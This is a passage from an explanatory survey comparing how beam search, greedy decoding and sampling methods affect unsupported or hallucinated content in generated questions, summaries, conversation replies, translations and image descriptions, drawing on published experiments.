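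The examples for one randomly selected passage, on the population of the United States, are five question-answer pairs from beam search and ten from sampling. All five beam search questions ask how many people live in the country, with small changes such as adding or dropping the date, and all five have the correct answer, 327,589,916.

Three of the sampled questions ask for the same number, and one of them is identical to a beam question. The others cover more of the passage, including the country's rank by population and the share of people who live in cities and suburbs. But Shakeri and colleagues judge two of the ten pairs wrong. In one, the question is which two cities have the highest populations, and the answer is "California and Texas", which are states. In the other, the question is which country is the most populous, and the answer is "third", the rank of the United States.

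In both pairs the answer doesn't fit the question, and random sampling is only part of the cause. This version of the system samples the question but picks the answer by greedy decoding. The printed scores are log probabilities of the answers, which indicate the model's confidence. "Third" had a probability of only 16%, but "California and Texas" had 83%, so the model strongly favoured a wrong answer once a question about two cities had been sampled.

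Beam search therefore makes no errors on the population passage, but everything it generates in the Dodds example is wrong. Both results fit the theory that beam search is as faithful as the model's most probable question. The population passage gives its main figure in the opening sentence, and a pretrained model can easily generate a question about it. The network in the Dodds example was weaker and assigned its highest probabilities to nonsense.

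Beam search's score of five out of five, against eight out of ten for sampling, is not much evidence that beam search is better in general. Its five pairs are wordings of one question, which makes them closer to one trial than to five. Even if the ten sampled pairs count as separate trials, two errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 56%. Beam search would also give only one question to a teacher who wanted five different ones.

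### Errors in a news story

Shakeri and colleagues also print sampled pairs for a CNN story about an outbreak of listeria, a food-borne infection, in the autumn of 2011. The source was contaminated cantaloupes. They compare three versions of their system:

1. The answer-first version samples an answer and then a question to go with it.
2. The question-first version samples the question and then the answer.
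3. The two-step version samples the question, feeds it back to the model together with the passage, and picks the answer by greedy decoding.

These are the clearest failures:

| Version | Question | Answer given | What the story contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | How many people have died from eating listeria from cantaloupe? | 14 | Fifteen deaths |
| Answer-first | Which state has had the most deaths? | Colorado | Five deaths in New Mexico, three in Colorado |
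| Question-first | Who did the CDC have in custody over the tainted cantaloupes? | Jensen Farms | A recall by the grower, and no arrests |
| Question-first | How old were most of the people who died from the listeria infection? | More than 60 | The age of most people who fell ill, not of those who died |
| Two-step | What was the first year of death from this outbreak? | 1998 | 1998 only as a date for comparison with earlier outbreaks |
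| Two-step | When did the CDC start reporting the Listeria monocytogenes bacteria? | Friday | A CDC count from the Tuesday before |

The custody question, like "Who was arrested?", has an unsupported premise. Both names in the question appear in the story, but nothing there suggests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, detained anyone. The answer also doesn't fit the question, because a farm can't be taken into custody.

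The unsupported claim in the question about the age of the dead is harder to notice. Most of the people who fell ill were over 60, and older adults are especially susceptible, so the claim is plausible, but the story doesn't state or imply it.

This question appears twice, word for word, among the ten question-first samples. Sampled errors are expected to vary between draws, so the repeat of a 13-word question suggests that the model gave this wording an unusually high probability. The error therefore probably did not come from sampling a word near the bottom of the shortlist. Beam search might have returned the same question, but Shakeri and colleagues print no beam-search questions for this story.

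The three versions also fail in different ways. Shakeri and colleagues count only three of the six printed answer-first pairs as correct. In each of the other versions, three of the ten pairs have a clear error, counting repeats and near-repeats. The question-first errors are all false premises, while the two-step errors are all wrong answers chosen by greedy decoding. With only 26 pairs from one story, these differences could easily be chance, but the two-step errors do show that greedy decoding can choose wrong answers even though it involves no randomness.

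### Why "14" passed the check

For each of four types of text, Shakeri and colleagues sampled ten question-answer pairs from each of 100,000 passages. They discarded every pair whose answer didn't occur in the passage, which removed between 10% and 15% of the pairs and left between 860,000 and 890,000 for each type.

The incorrect death toll of 14 passed this simple string check because the story gives September 14 as the date of the cantaloupe recall. The correct answer, written as "15", would have failed because the story has only the word "Fifteen".

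The order of generation may explain the error. The answer-first version had already generated "14" as the answer when it began the question. "On what day in September did the farm issue the recall?" would have made a correct pair, but the model generated a question about deaths, which is a natural thing to ask about in an outbreak.

By coincidence, the answer of 14 had been the correct death toll a day earlier. Food Safety News' *Listeria Outbreak* (2011) reported 14 deaths as of Thursday. The CNN story gives only Tuesday's count of 13 and Friday's count of 15, so the answer was out of date and also contradicts the source.

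The 10% to 15% figure is not a hallucination rate, because it includes correct answers in a different form from the text, such as "15", and leaves out wrong answers that match some part of the text. All six wrong answers in the table consist of words or numbers from the story. There is also no equivalent figure for beam search, so this one can't be used to compare the methods.

### Cases that are hard to judge

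Shakeri and colleagues print some of the other passages only in part. One is a medical abstract about K20, a gene used as a marker for the spread of bowel cancer. A sampled question asks for the 95% confidence interval "of the mutation analysis", and the answer is 87.1–99.9%. The printed part gives this interval for the specificity of K20, meaning how reliably the marker is absent in people without cancer, so the question's premise looks unsupported. However, the study also looked at mutations in another gene, and the missing part of the abstract could contain a mutation analysis with its own interval. The pair is probably wrong, but we can't confirm that from the printed text.

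The two-step version generated eight question-answer pairs from a table about the Tampa Bay Lightning, an ice hockey team. Shakeri and colleagues count one as incorrect, the question "What team is Tampa Bay's home arena?" with the answer "Amalie Arena". The answer had a probability of 99.5%, so a high score for an answer does not show that the question makes sense.

In another of the eight pairs, the question is who owns Tampa Bay Sports and Entertainment, and the answer is Jeffrey Vinik. The table lists the company as the team's owner and Vinik as the company's chairman. A chairman doesn't necessarily own the company, so the source doesn't support the pair, even if it is true. Shakeri and colleagues accept it. Judges who differ on cases like this will report different error rates for the same outputs, which matters when the gap between two decoding methods is small.

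### Outside knowledge in a question

The unsupported content in the Tampa Bay pair is in the answer, but a question can also add facts about its subject that are not in the passage. *On the Importance of Diversity in Question Generation for QA* (Sultan, Chandel and colleagues, 2020) includes four questions generated by a fine-tuned RoBERTa model using nucleus sampling with at most 20 candidate tokens per step. In the source passage, *Time* magazine puts Nikola Tesla on its cover for his 75th birthday in 1931, and more than 70 pioneers in science and engineering send him letters. The target answer is "Tesla".

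One generated question is which "mad scientist" more than 70 people congratulated on his birthday. The passage doesn't mention madness or call Tesla a scientist. Sultan and colleagues attribute the phrase to the model's knowledge of Tesla's reputation. They present it as a strength because they wanted varied questions for training question-answering systems, but they add that variety helps only if the questions are accurate enough.

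The phrase is unsupported content under the definition of faithfulness. A question-answering system may still benefit from learning that people refer to Tesla this way, but in a reading test the phrase would favour students who already know his reputation and could mislead those who rely on the passage.

Two of the other questions make a milder addition by referring to a "famous scientist". One of them, "What famous scientist was also 75?", also implies that somebody else was 75, but the passage mentions no such person. The remaining question, about who appeared on the cover on his 75th birthday, uses only information from the passage.

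A strict noun filter like Krishna and Iyyer's would delete three of the four questions because the passage has "science" but not "scientist". It would remove the "mad scientist", but also a harmless question about which famous scientist was on the cover in 1931. For the cantaloupe story, the filter would delete the questions about custody and the age of the dead. It would catch the question about age only because the story never uses the noun "infection". If that question used "bacteria" instead, it would pass with the same unsupported premise.

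Sultan and colleagues do not print any beam search questions for the Tesla passage. Beam search might also have produced "mad scientist", since a well-known nickname can be more probable than a rare invented detail.

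## Controlled comparisons: the same model with different decoding methods

A controlled comparison gives one model the same inputs and changes only the decoding method, so it can measure how often each method adds unsupported content. The closest experiments had models continue encyclopedia entries, reply in conversations, summarize news or describe images. None had models write questions, so they are only indirect evidence about question-answer pairs.

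Several of these comparisons also include greedy decoding. Comparing it with sampling shows the effect of randomness, and comparing it with beam search shows the effect of looking further ahead.

### Sentences checked against Wikipedia

The most detailed comparison of top-k sampling and beam search comes from Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on news articles. Each prompt was the title and first sentence of one of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. The model continued each prompt for 256 tokens, and an automatic fact-checker compared the first five sentences with Wikipedia, labelling each as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. A sentence counts as checkable if it is labelled supported or refuted.

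The fact-checker rated 70.2% of the checkable sentences from top-k sampling as supported by Wikipedia, compared with 84.5% of those from beam search. But it caught only 5.8% of the sentences that human annotators judged refuted, and it confirmed only 37% of the sentences in Wikipedia's own articles.

The human checks are more reliable. Annotators read the outputs for 200 of the prompts, with five annotations for each sentence.

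| Human check | Top-k sampling | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, out of checkable sentences | 41.4% | 42.2% | 64.6% |
| Supported, out of all sentences | 27.2% | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| Distinct and supported, out of all sentences | 20.1% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| Repetitions | 16.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

Beam search leads top-k sampling by 23 points on checkable sentences, and greedy decoding leads top-k sampling by less than one. Greedy decoding also involves no randomness, so almost all of beam search's lead comes from the search rather than the absence of randomness.

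The settings help explain this. Massarelli and colleagues tried many settings for each method on a smaller model and kept the ones that produced the most distinct supported sentences. These were k = 2 for top-k sampling and a beam size of 15 for beam search. A k of 2 is about as close to greedy decoding as top-k sampling can get. Massarelli and colleagues report that larger values of k made the text less accurate, so a more common setting such as 10 or 50 would probably have widened the gap.

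### Equal numbers of true statements

With both methods, 20.1% of sentences are supported and distinct, or about one sentence in each five-sentence text. Beam search produces more supported sentences overall, about 2.2 per text compared with about 1.4 for top-k sampling, but the difference consists entirely of repeats, so a reader learns no more from the beam search text.

The reader is told fewer false things, though. If repeats are left out, Wikipedia supported 65.1% of the checkable sentences from beam search and 41.2% of those from top-k sampling. With one true statement per text in both cases, this works out at roughly 0.5 distinct false statements per text for beam search and 1.4 for top-k sampling. (These are estimates, because the published percentages are averages over prompts.)

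Beam search's advantage therefore depends on the purpose. It doesn't help someone who wants as many true statements as possible, but it leaves about a third as many false ones for someone who has to find and remove them. The tie in true statements also depends on the tuning, because Massarelli and colleagues chose both settings to maximise distinct supported sentences. At a larger k, top-k sampling might well have lost on this measure too.

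Even the 65.1% may make beam search look better than it is. Each prompt contains a sentence from Wikipedia, so a model that copies its prompt produces a supported sentence, and the first copy counts as distinct. Massarelli and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In a test with their smallest model, text from beam search scored more than twice as high as text from top-k sampling for word overlap with the relevant Wikipedia page. The higher score could come from copying the prompt or from staying on the subject.

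### Princess Margaret

One prompt introduces Princess Margaret, born in 1930, as the younger daughter of King George VI and the only sibling of Queen Elizabeth II. With beam search, the model repeated this true sentence over and over without adding any information.

Top-k sampling produced five different sentences, and only the one describing her as the younger daughter of the king and queen is right. In the others, she married into the royal family in 1939, when she was nine at most, is a cousin of the Queen, and was born in the same year as the Queen Mother in one sentence and Queen Elizabeth in another. The prompt alone rules out her being a cousin. Since k was 2, every token was one of the model's two most probable choices, so the errors didn't come from low-ranked words.

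Massarelli and colleagues also ran beam search with a rule against repeating any run of 20 tokens. To avoid repeating a sentence, the program made small changes to it, so Margaret became the king's "eldest daughter" and then his "eldest child". Such changes can make a faithful copy false. Over the 200 prompts, the rule lowered the share of checkable sentences that were supported from 64.6% to 56.9%. With delayed beam search, a hybrid that samples the start of each sentence and then switches to beam search, the share was 50.2%.

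Massarelli and colleagues chose the Margaret example to show repetition. Beam search did much better on an example they chose at random, about the Boston crime boss Whitey Bulger. It produced four different, correct sentences about his capture, conviction, sentence and death, then repeated the first. Top-k sampling also got most of the story right, but generated the false claim that he was released in 2014. He died in prison in 2018.

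These results measure factuality, not faithfulness. The model was given only one sentence and wrote the rest from what it had learned in training, and the annotators checked its text against Wikipedia, not the prompt. By this standard, the question that called Töregene Khatun a Mongol ruler would have counted as factual.

### Replies based on a passage

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) compared decoding methods on a task with source text. They used BART-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters, to write replies in conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia passages. One version of the system saw only the conversation, and others first retrieved five passages from Wikipedia.

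F1 and knowledge F1 measure the word overlap between a reply and another text, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 compares the reply with what the person wrote at that point, and knowledge F1 compares it with the passage the person relied on.

| Decoding method | F1, no passages | Knowledge F1, no passages | F1, with passages | Knowledge F1, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20.9 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
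| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

When the model is given passages, top-k sampling scores 14% lower than beam search on ordinary F1 but 28% lower on knowledge F1. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.3 nearly matches beam search on ordinary F1 but scores 9% lower on knowledge F1, a drop that a developer who checked only ordinary F1 would miss. Shuster and colleagues interpret the larger drops in knowledge F1 as a sign that the sampled replies are fluent but contain more hallucinations.

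Top-k sampling also removes most of the benefit of having a source. With beam search, retrieving passages raises knowledge F1 from 17.6 to 26.5. With top-k sampling and the same passages, the score is only 19.0, barely above beam search without passages. A second retrieval system shows a similar gap, scoring 27.8 with beam search and 19.9 with top-k sampling.

Knowledge F1 is an indirect measure of hallucination, but apparently a good one. Shuster and colleagues had annotators judge 100 replies from each of nine systems, and the correlation between a system's knowledge F1 and its hallucination rate was –0.95, compared with –0.55 for ordinary F1. However, the nine systems differed mainly in how they retrieved passages, so nobody has confirmed that the correlation is as strong when the decoding method changes.

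The score has two other weaknesses. It rewards copying, since a reply that just repeated the passage would get 100, while the replies people wrote average 35.9. It also penalises a reply that is faithful to a different passage from the one the person used. The beam search runs also had a minimum length and a ban on repeating any three-token sequence, so the decoding method may not be the only cause of the difference.

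### News summaries

Summarization is a stricter test than conversation because a summary has to stay with its source throughout, while a reply can be good without using the passage. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared greedy decoding, beam search with a beam size of 10 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, but didn't test top-k sampling. It used two versions of BART-large, one for each of two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries have several sentences and stay close to the wording of the article, while the XSum summaries are a single sentence and much freer.

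The table gives two of the paper's four automatic measures of faithfulness. FactCC is a trained classifier that predicts whether a summary agrees with its article, and higher scores are better. DAE checks the grammatical relations in the summary, such as who did what, against the article. It is an error score, so lower is better.

| Collection and measure | Nucleus sampling | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
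|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, FactCC | 54.1 | 69.6 | 84.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DAE errors | 21.6 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| XSum, FactCC | 21.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| XSum, DAE errors | 76.2 | 65.4 | 63.5 |

Nucleus sampling is the least faithful method on every measure. Beam search is the most faithful on all but one, FactCC on XSum, where it scores half a point below greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues report the same overall trend in crowd workers' ratings.

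Moving from greedy decoding to beam search cuts DAE errors by 60% on CNN/Daily Mail but by only 3% on XSum. A likely reason is that the human-written summaries in XSum often contain details missing from the article. For a model trained on them, the most probable summary is often unsupported too, so a better search doesn't help much.

If a question generator was trained on questions that often assume things their passages don't state, the XSum result is the better guide to what changing the decoding method can achieve.

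Wan and colleagues also varied the beam size. With larger beams, the most faithful candidate summary became more faithful, but the top-ranked one improved only slightly. The first trend is partly expected, since the best of 20 candidates will usually score higher than the best of 5 on any measure. Still, the candidates often included a summary that scored better than the top-ranked one. This fits the prediction that widening the beam does not steadily improve faithfulness, though it did not reduce faithfulness here.

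More faithful summaries did not always overlap more with the human-written ones. On ROUGE-L, which measures this overlap, beam search scored slightly lower than greedy decoding on CNN/Daily Mail (30.0 against 30.9) and slightly higher on XSum (37.1 against 36.2).

### Objects that are not in the picture

Unsupported content is easier to count in image descriptions, because people have already listed the objects in many standard test images. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) asked image-language models to describe all the objects in 5,000 photographs, then calculated the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the photograph. For two of the models, they compared nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) with beam search (beam size 5).

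Of the objects InstructBLIP mentioned, 10.4% were absent from the photographs under nucleus sampling and 7.6% under beam search. For mPLUG-Owl, the figures were 30.2% and 25.3%. With so many photographs, the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences between models are much larger, so a developer could gain more here by choosing the better model.

Beam search might have done better simply by naming fewer objects, which can be checked using the published averages. InstructBLIP mentioned 5.6 objects per image under sampling and 5.1 under beam search. Beam search removed about 0.2 absent objects per image and about 0.3 real ones, so some of the gain in accuracy came with a loss of completeness. mPLUG-Owl mentioned 6.9 objects under sampling and 6.7 under beam search. Here beam search removed nearly 0.4 absent objects and added almost 0.2 real ones, which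 is a clear improvement.

Fieback and colleagues also changed the repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already occurred less likely to occur again. They used a penalty of 1.5 for beam search and none for sampling. The penalty could have helped by stopping the model from repeating itself, or hurt by pushing it to mention objects that weren't there. Without a run that changes only one of the two settings, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to beam search.

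*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. The study tested a way to reduce hallucinations, but it also ran the model without it, using several decoding methods. The model, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, was asked to describe 1,000 photographs in detail.

| Decoding method | Descriptions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentioned | Real objects that the description includes | Average length |
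|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 50.8% | 15.0% | 77.6% | 99.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.7 | 52.4% | 15.4% | 76.2% | 98.5 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 52.8% | 16.0% | 74.5% | 102.9 |

Top-k sampling comes last on all three measures of content. Its descriptions mention more absent objects than those from greedy decoding and leave out more of the real ones, so the randomness doesn't improve coverage within a single description. When Zhang and colleagues combined top-k or nucleus sampling with a temperature of 0.5, absent objects fell to between 14.4% and 14.9% of mentions, still a higher rate than with greedy decoding.

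These differences are modest. With 1,000 descriptions per method, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points in the first column. The order of the methods matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment did not include beam search, so it measures only the effect of randomness.

### A test that sampling won

In one 2026 comparison, by contrast, nucleus sampling scored higher than beam search. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, also ran an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with different decoding methods. On MMVP, a test of questions about visual details that models tend to miss, nucleus sampling scored 32.3%, greedy decoding 30.3% and beam search 29.7%. On four parts of another test, MME, nucleus sampling scored a total of 612 points, and greedy decoding and beam search 605 each.

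This is weak evidence for sampling. MMVP has only 300 questions, so the gap between 32.3% and 29.7% is about eight questions and could easily be due to chance. On MME, nucleus sampling gained about 11 points on questions about position and 2 on colour, but lost 6 on counting. The main results table in the same paper gives the untreated model only 565 points on these four parts, so some difference in set-up moved the score by 40 points, more than five times the gap between the decoding methods.

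Beam search also had little chance to affect the results of this test, because MME questions require a yes or a no, which is a single token. Looking ahead can't change a one-word answer, which is probably why beam search and greedy decoding got identical scores on all four parts. The beam size was also only 2, compared with 15 in the Wikipedia experiment.

The nucleus sampling was so mild that it often wasn't random. Yin and colleagues used p = 0.7 with a temperature of 0.5. Suppose that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 and "no" 0.35, and that the program applies the temperature first, as is usual. The temperature raises "yes" to

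0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78

This is above 0.7, so "yes" becomes the only candidate. The same happens whenever the most probable answer has a probability above about 0.60. Sampling can change an answer only when the top two answers have similar probabilities, and in those cases the first is not much better than the second.

In the bridge example, these settings would always produce the correct year, while top-k sampling with k = 10 and no temperature adjustment would produce a wrong one 28% of the time. An experiment with mild nucleus sampling therefore provides little information about top-k sampling at its usual settings.

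### Length and scoring

Descriptions and summaries can differ in length, and longer texts have more room for errors. This matters most when a measure counts whole texts. Suppose that each object in a description has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A description with six objects then has a chance of

1 – 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

of including at least one absent object. With five objects, the chance is 41%. A decoding method that mentions one object fewer would seem to improve by six points without being any more accurate about the objects it does mention.

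Zhang and colleagues found this kind of effect in VTI, an earlier method that reduces hallucinations by adjusting a model's internal activity. VTI lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 48.8% to 40.7%, but also cut their average length from 98.7 to 80.3. They traced the shorter descriptions to a change in the model's scores that made the end token more likely to be selected.

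Measuring absent objects as a share of all objects mentioned avoids most but not all of this problem. Fieback and colleagues cite earlier work that found more hallucinations towards the end of a description than at the beginning, so a method that stops early leaves out the part where they are more common. Length can't explain much of the difference in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because the descriptions from top-k sampling were only 4% longer than the greedy ones, while their share of absent objects was 19% higher.

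Which method does better can also depend on the measure. In the Wikipedia experiment, beam search scores far higher than top-k sampling when every supported sentence counts, but the two are level when repeats are excluded. Visual question tests such as MMVP count wrong answers, which may come from a failure to see a detail in the image. They don't count extra claims, because short answers rarely contain any. The experiments on longer texts come closer to measuring unsupported content, and beam search beats sampling in all of those that include it.

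A generated question falls between these two kinds of output. It is shorter than a summary, so beam search has fewer tokens to choose, but it is long enough to contain names, dates and assumptions.

### Newer language models

Direct comparisons on newer text models are hard to find, but *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) provides some indirect evidence for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It describes a program that looks for hallucinations by having a model regenerate the key facts of a text and checking whether they match. In most settings, the program detected hallucinations better when the model regenerated these facts by beam search with a beam size of 5 than by greedy decoding. This suggests that beam search can still make short factual answers more reliable in models of this size. But the experiment measured only how well the program detected hallucinations, which could improve without the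 regenerated facts being correct more often.

One reason for the shortage is that, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of chat systems have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing. Researchers who test current models therefore tend to compare sampling settings with each other or with greedy decoding, as Zhang and colleagues did.

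## Experiments on errors that models rate as likely

Beam search was more faithful than sampling in most of the controlled comparisons, but in theory it can also be less faithful. In the flood example, an unsupported question with a probability of 0.40 outranks four supported ones with 0.15 each. The Dodds questions, in which all three beams rest on false premises, are the most direct sign that this happens in question generation. The models in this section's experiments translated, conversed or answered questions but did not write them, so the experiments can show that probable text is sometimes unsupported, but not how often this affects generated questions.

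### Translation outside the training domain

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the German sentence, so a single wrong date would not count.

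With a beam size of 4, hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of the medical translations and 33% to 35% of the other translations. For a Koran verse with the instruction not to listen to those who deny the truth, the model produced "Do not drive or use machines", a typical medicine leaflet warning that is comparable to a stock question in question generation.

Wang and Sennrich then changed only the beam size in two versions of the model. One version was trained with label smoothing, which discourages a model from giving nearly all the probability to one token. The table shows the results on the unfamiliar texts.

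| Beam size | Hallucinations, no smoothing | BLEU, no smoothing | Hallucinations, with smoothing | BLEU, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy decoding) | 28% | 8.9 | 27% | 10.6 |
| 4 | 35% | 9.7 | 33% | 11.2 |
| 50 | 37% | 9.3 | 39% | 9.4 |

Going from greedy decoding to a beam size of 4 improves BLEU, the overlap with human translations, but adds six or seven points of hallucinations. The extra hallucinations are therefore not just a symptom of generally worse translation. A developer who chose the beam size by BLEU would pick 4 and not notice them. Both measures get worse only at a beam size of 50.

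The rates for beam sizes 1 and 50 come from 200 translations each. The rise from 27% to 39% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller changes are less certain.

### Why a wider beam kept unrelated text

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. On the unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the model gave both about the same probability per token.

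An unrelated sentence falls behind the correct translation in probability mostly at the start. Greedy decoding usually drops it there, but a wide beam can keep it long enough for it to become more probable than the correct translation. On medical texts, the correct opening was so much more probable that unrelated sentences rarely stayed in the beam.

Wang and Sennrich attribute part of the problem to exposure bias. During ordinary training, a model always sees the correct preceding words, so it can learn to rely on them too much and on the source too little. They trained the model further with a method that scores its own translations against human ones. This lowered the hallucination rate from 33% to 26% at a beam size of 4, but the rate rose to 32% at a beam size of 50.

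The experiment didn't include sampling, so it can't show that top-k sampling would have been safer. Sampling might have been worse, since the model would also readily continue a wrong opening drawn at random. The models were also small and narrowly trained, while current models are trained on text from almost every field. The closest parallel in question generation would be a small model trained on Wikipedia questions and used on contracts or hospital notes.

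### Generic replies

Some common text, unlike the leaflet warning, has almost no content. In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) compared beam search with top-k sampling (k = 30) in models that reply in conversations. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, 34% of the beam search replies were "um-hum", and the second most common reply made up another 28%.

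With sampling, no single reply made up more than about 8% on average. Top-k sampling with a fairly large k returns replies roughly in proportion to the model's probabilities, so beam search multiplied the share of "um-hum" at least fourfold. The problem was smaller on a collection of everyday conversations, where the most common reply made up 1.7% of the beam search output and 0.6% of the sampled output.

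Generic outputs are not always unsupported. "Um-hum" claims and presupposes nothing, so it can't contradict a source. "What is this passage about?" suits any passage. "How many people died?" is also common, but it presupposes deaths, so it is faithful only to passages that mention some. Favouring common text can produce all three outputs, but only the last can add unsupported content. He and colleagues measured variety, so their 34% figure is not a hallucination rate.

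### Why training leaves errors probable

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can give errors a substantial probability even if its training data contain none. They relate generating text to an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. In its simplest form, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate – V/E – δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid texts from errors in a test set with equal shares of each. V and E are the numbers of possible valid texts and errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. Ordinary training keeps δ small because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

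A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, for example, from patterns in the data, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

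The formula gives the error rate of random samples, so it doesn't directly limit the error rate of beam search. But if a model has learned nothing about a date, its most probable guess is no better than the others. Beam search would return that same guess every time, and a developer could easily mistake the consistency for knowledge.

If the passage states the date, the model doesn't have to guess it. The argument therefore applies to question generation mainly where the passage omits something and the model fills it in. But a model can make errors even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. In ten separate attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one.

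Later training could teach models to express uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting t/(1 – t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence would average 0.8 – 0.2 × 9 = –1 point by answering and should not answer.

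### How often confident answers are wrong

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They kept trivia and general-knowledge questions the model got right six times out of six. They placed each question in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the greedy answer became wrong.

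They measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens
- semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups

For each measure, they set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it and so counted as confident. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a different figure.

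In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured the latter on a task with a source text. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions, each with an excerpt from a company's financial filings. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and eight more times by sampling with k = 20, p = 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7. A greedy answer counted as confident if all eight samples agreed with it. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

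| Model | Confident answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were confident |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 13% |

In most of the confident errors, the model either miscalculated from the right figures or missed a figure it needed, for example by reading the wrong year. The source doesn't support these answers, but there are fewer ways to make such mistakes when a question only asks for a fact stated in the source.

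Confidence is a much better sign when the task is to restate the source. Xiao and Wang had a small model describe Wikipedia tables in single sentences. Annotators judged 99.0% of sentences to be faithful in the 5% of the output with the lowest average entropy, compared with 41.3% in the 5% with the highest. However, these sentences describe different tables, some easier than others, so the result doesn't show that the most probable of several sentences about the same table is the most faithful.

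The wording of an answer is little help in spotting errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters scored 5,620 model responses, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

### Model errors or decoding errors?

These errors depend on both the model's probabilities and the search method. In the filings experiment, many wrong answers remained after eight rounds of sampling, which supports the view that the errors originate in the model. In the translation experiment, a wider beam raised hallucinations from 27% to 39% with the same model, because it selected more of the unrelated translations that the model had rated as probable.

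Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for wrong answers that a different choice of token might have avoided. In one case the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a total probability of 0.501 to tokens that could begin one of these names, including "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", which began a wrong answer, because it was the most probable token at 0.312. A random draw would have started a correct name about half the time.

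The split between wordings that the theory describes seems to cause few errors. Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-trained models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters on short questions without a source. In 3% to 10% of the wrong answers, greedy decoding began with a wrong token although the correct answer's possible first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. Sampling could fix even fewer errors than this, because it would still miss a correct answer with a probability of 0.2 in most draws.

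They also report a larger figure, 16% to 47%, which includes answers that began correctly and then went wrong, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to the right answer.

### What rerunning can reveal

Even when an error comes from the model, the decoding method affects whether anyone notices it. Beam search returns the same output on every run, so rerunning it can't reveal an error, even if the model spread its probability over many different outputs. In the flood example, repeated samples would conflict, which would suggest that something needs checking.

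Sampling can't reveal an error when the samples repeat it. On the company filings, eight samples would have missed 62% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but flagged most of Llama-3.1-8B's.

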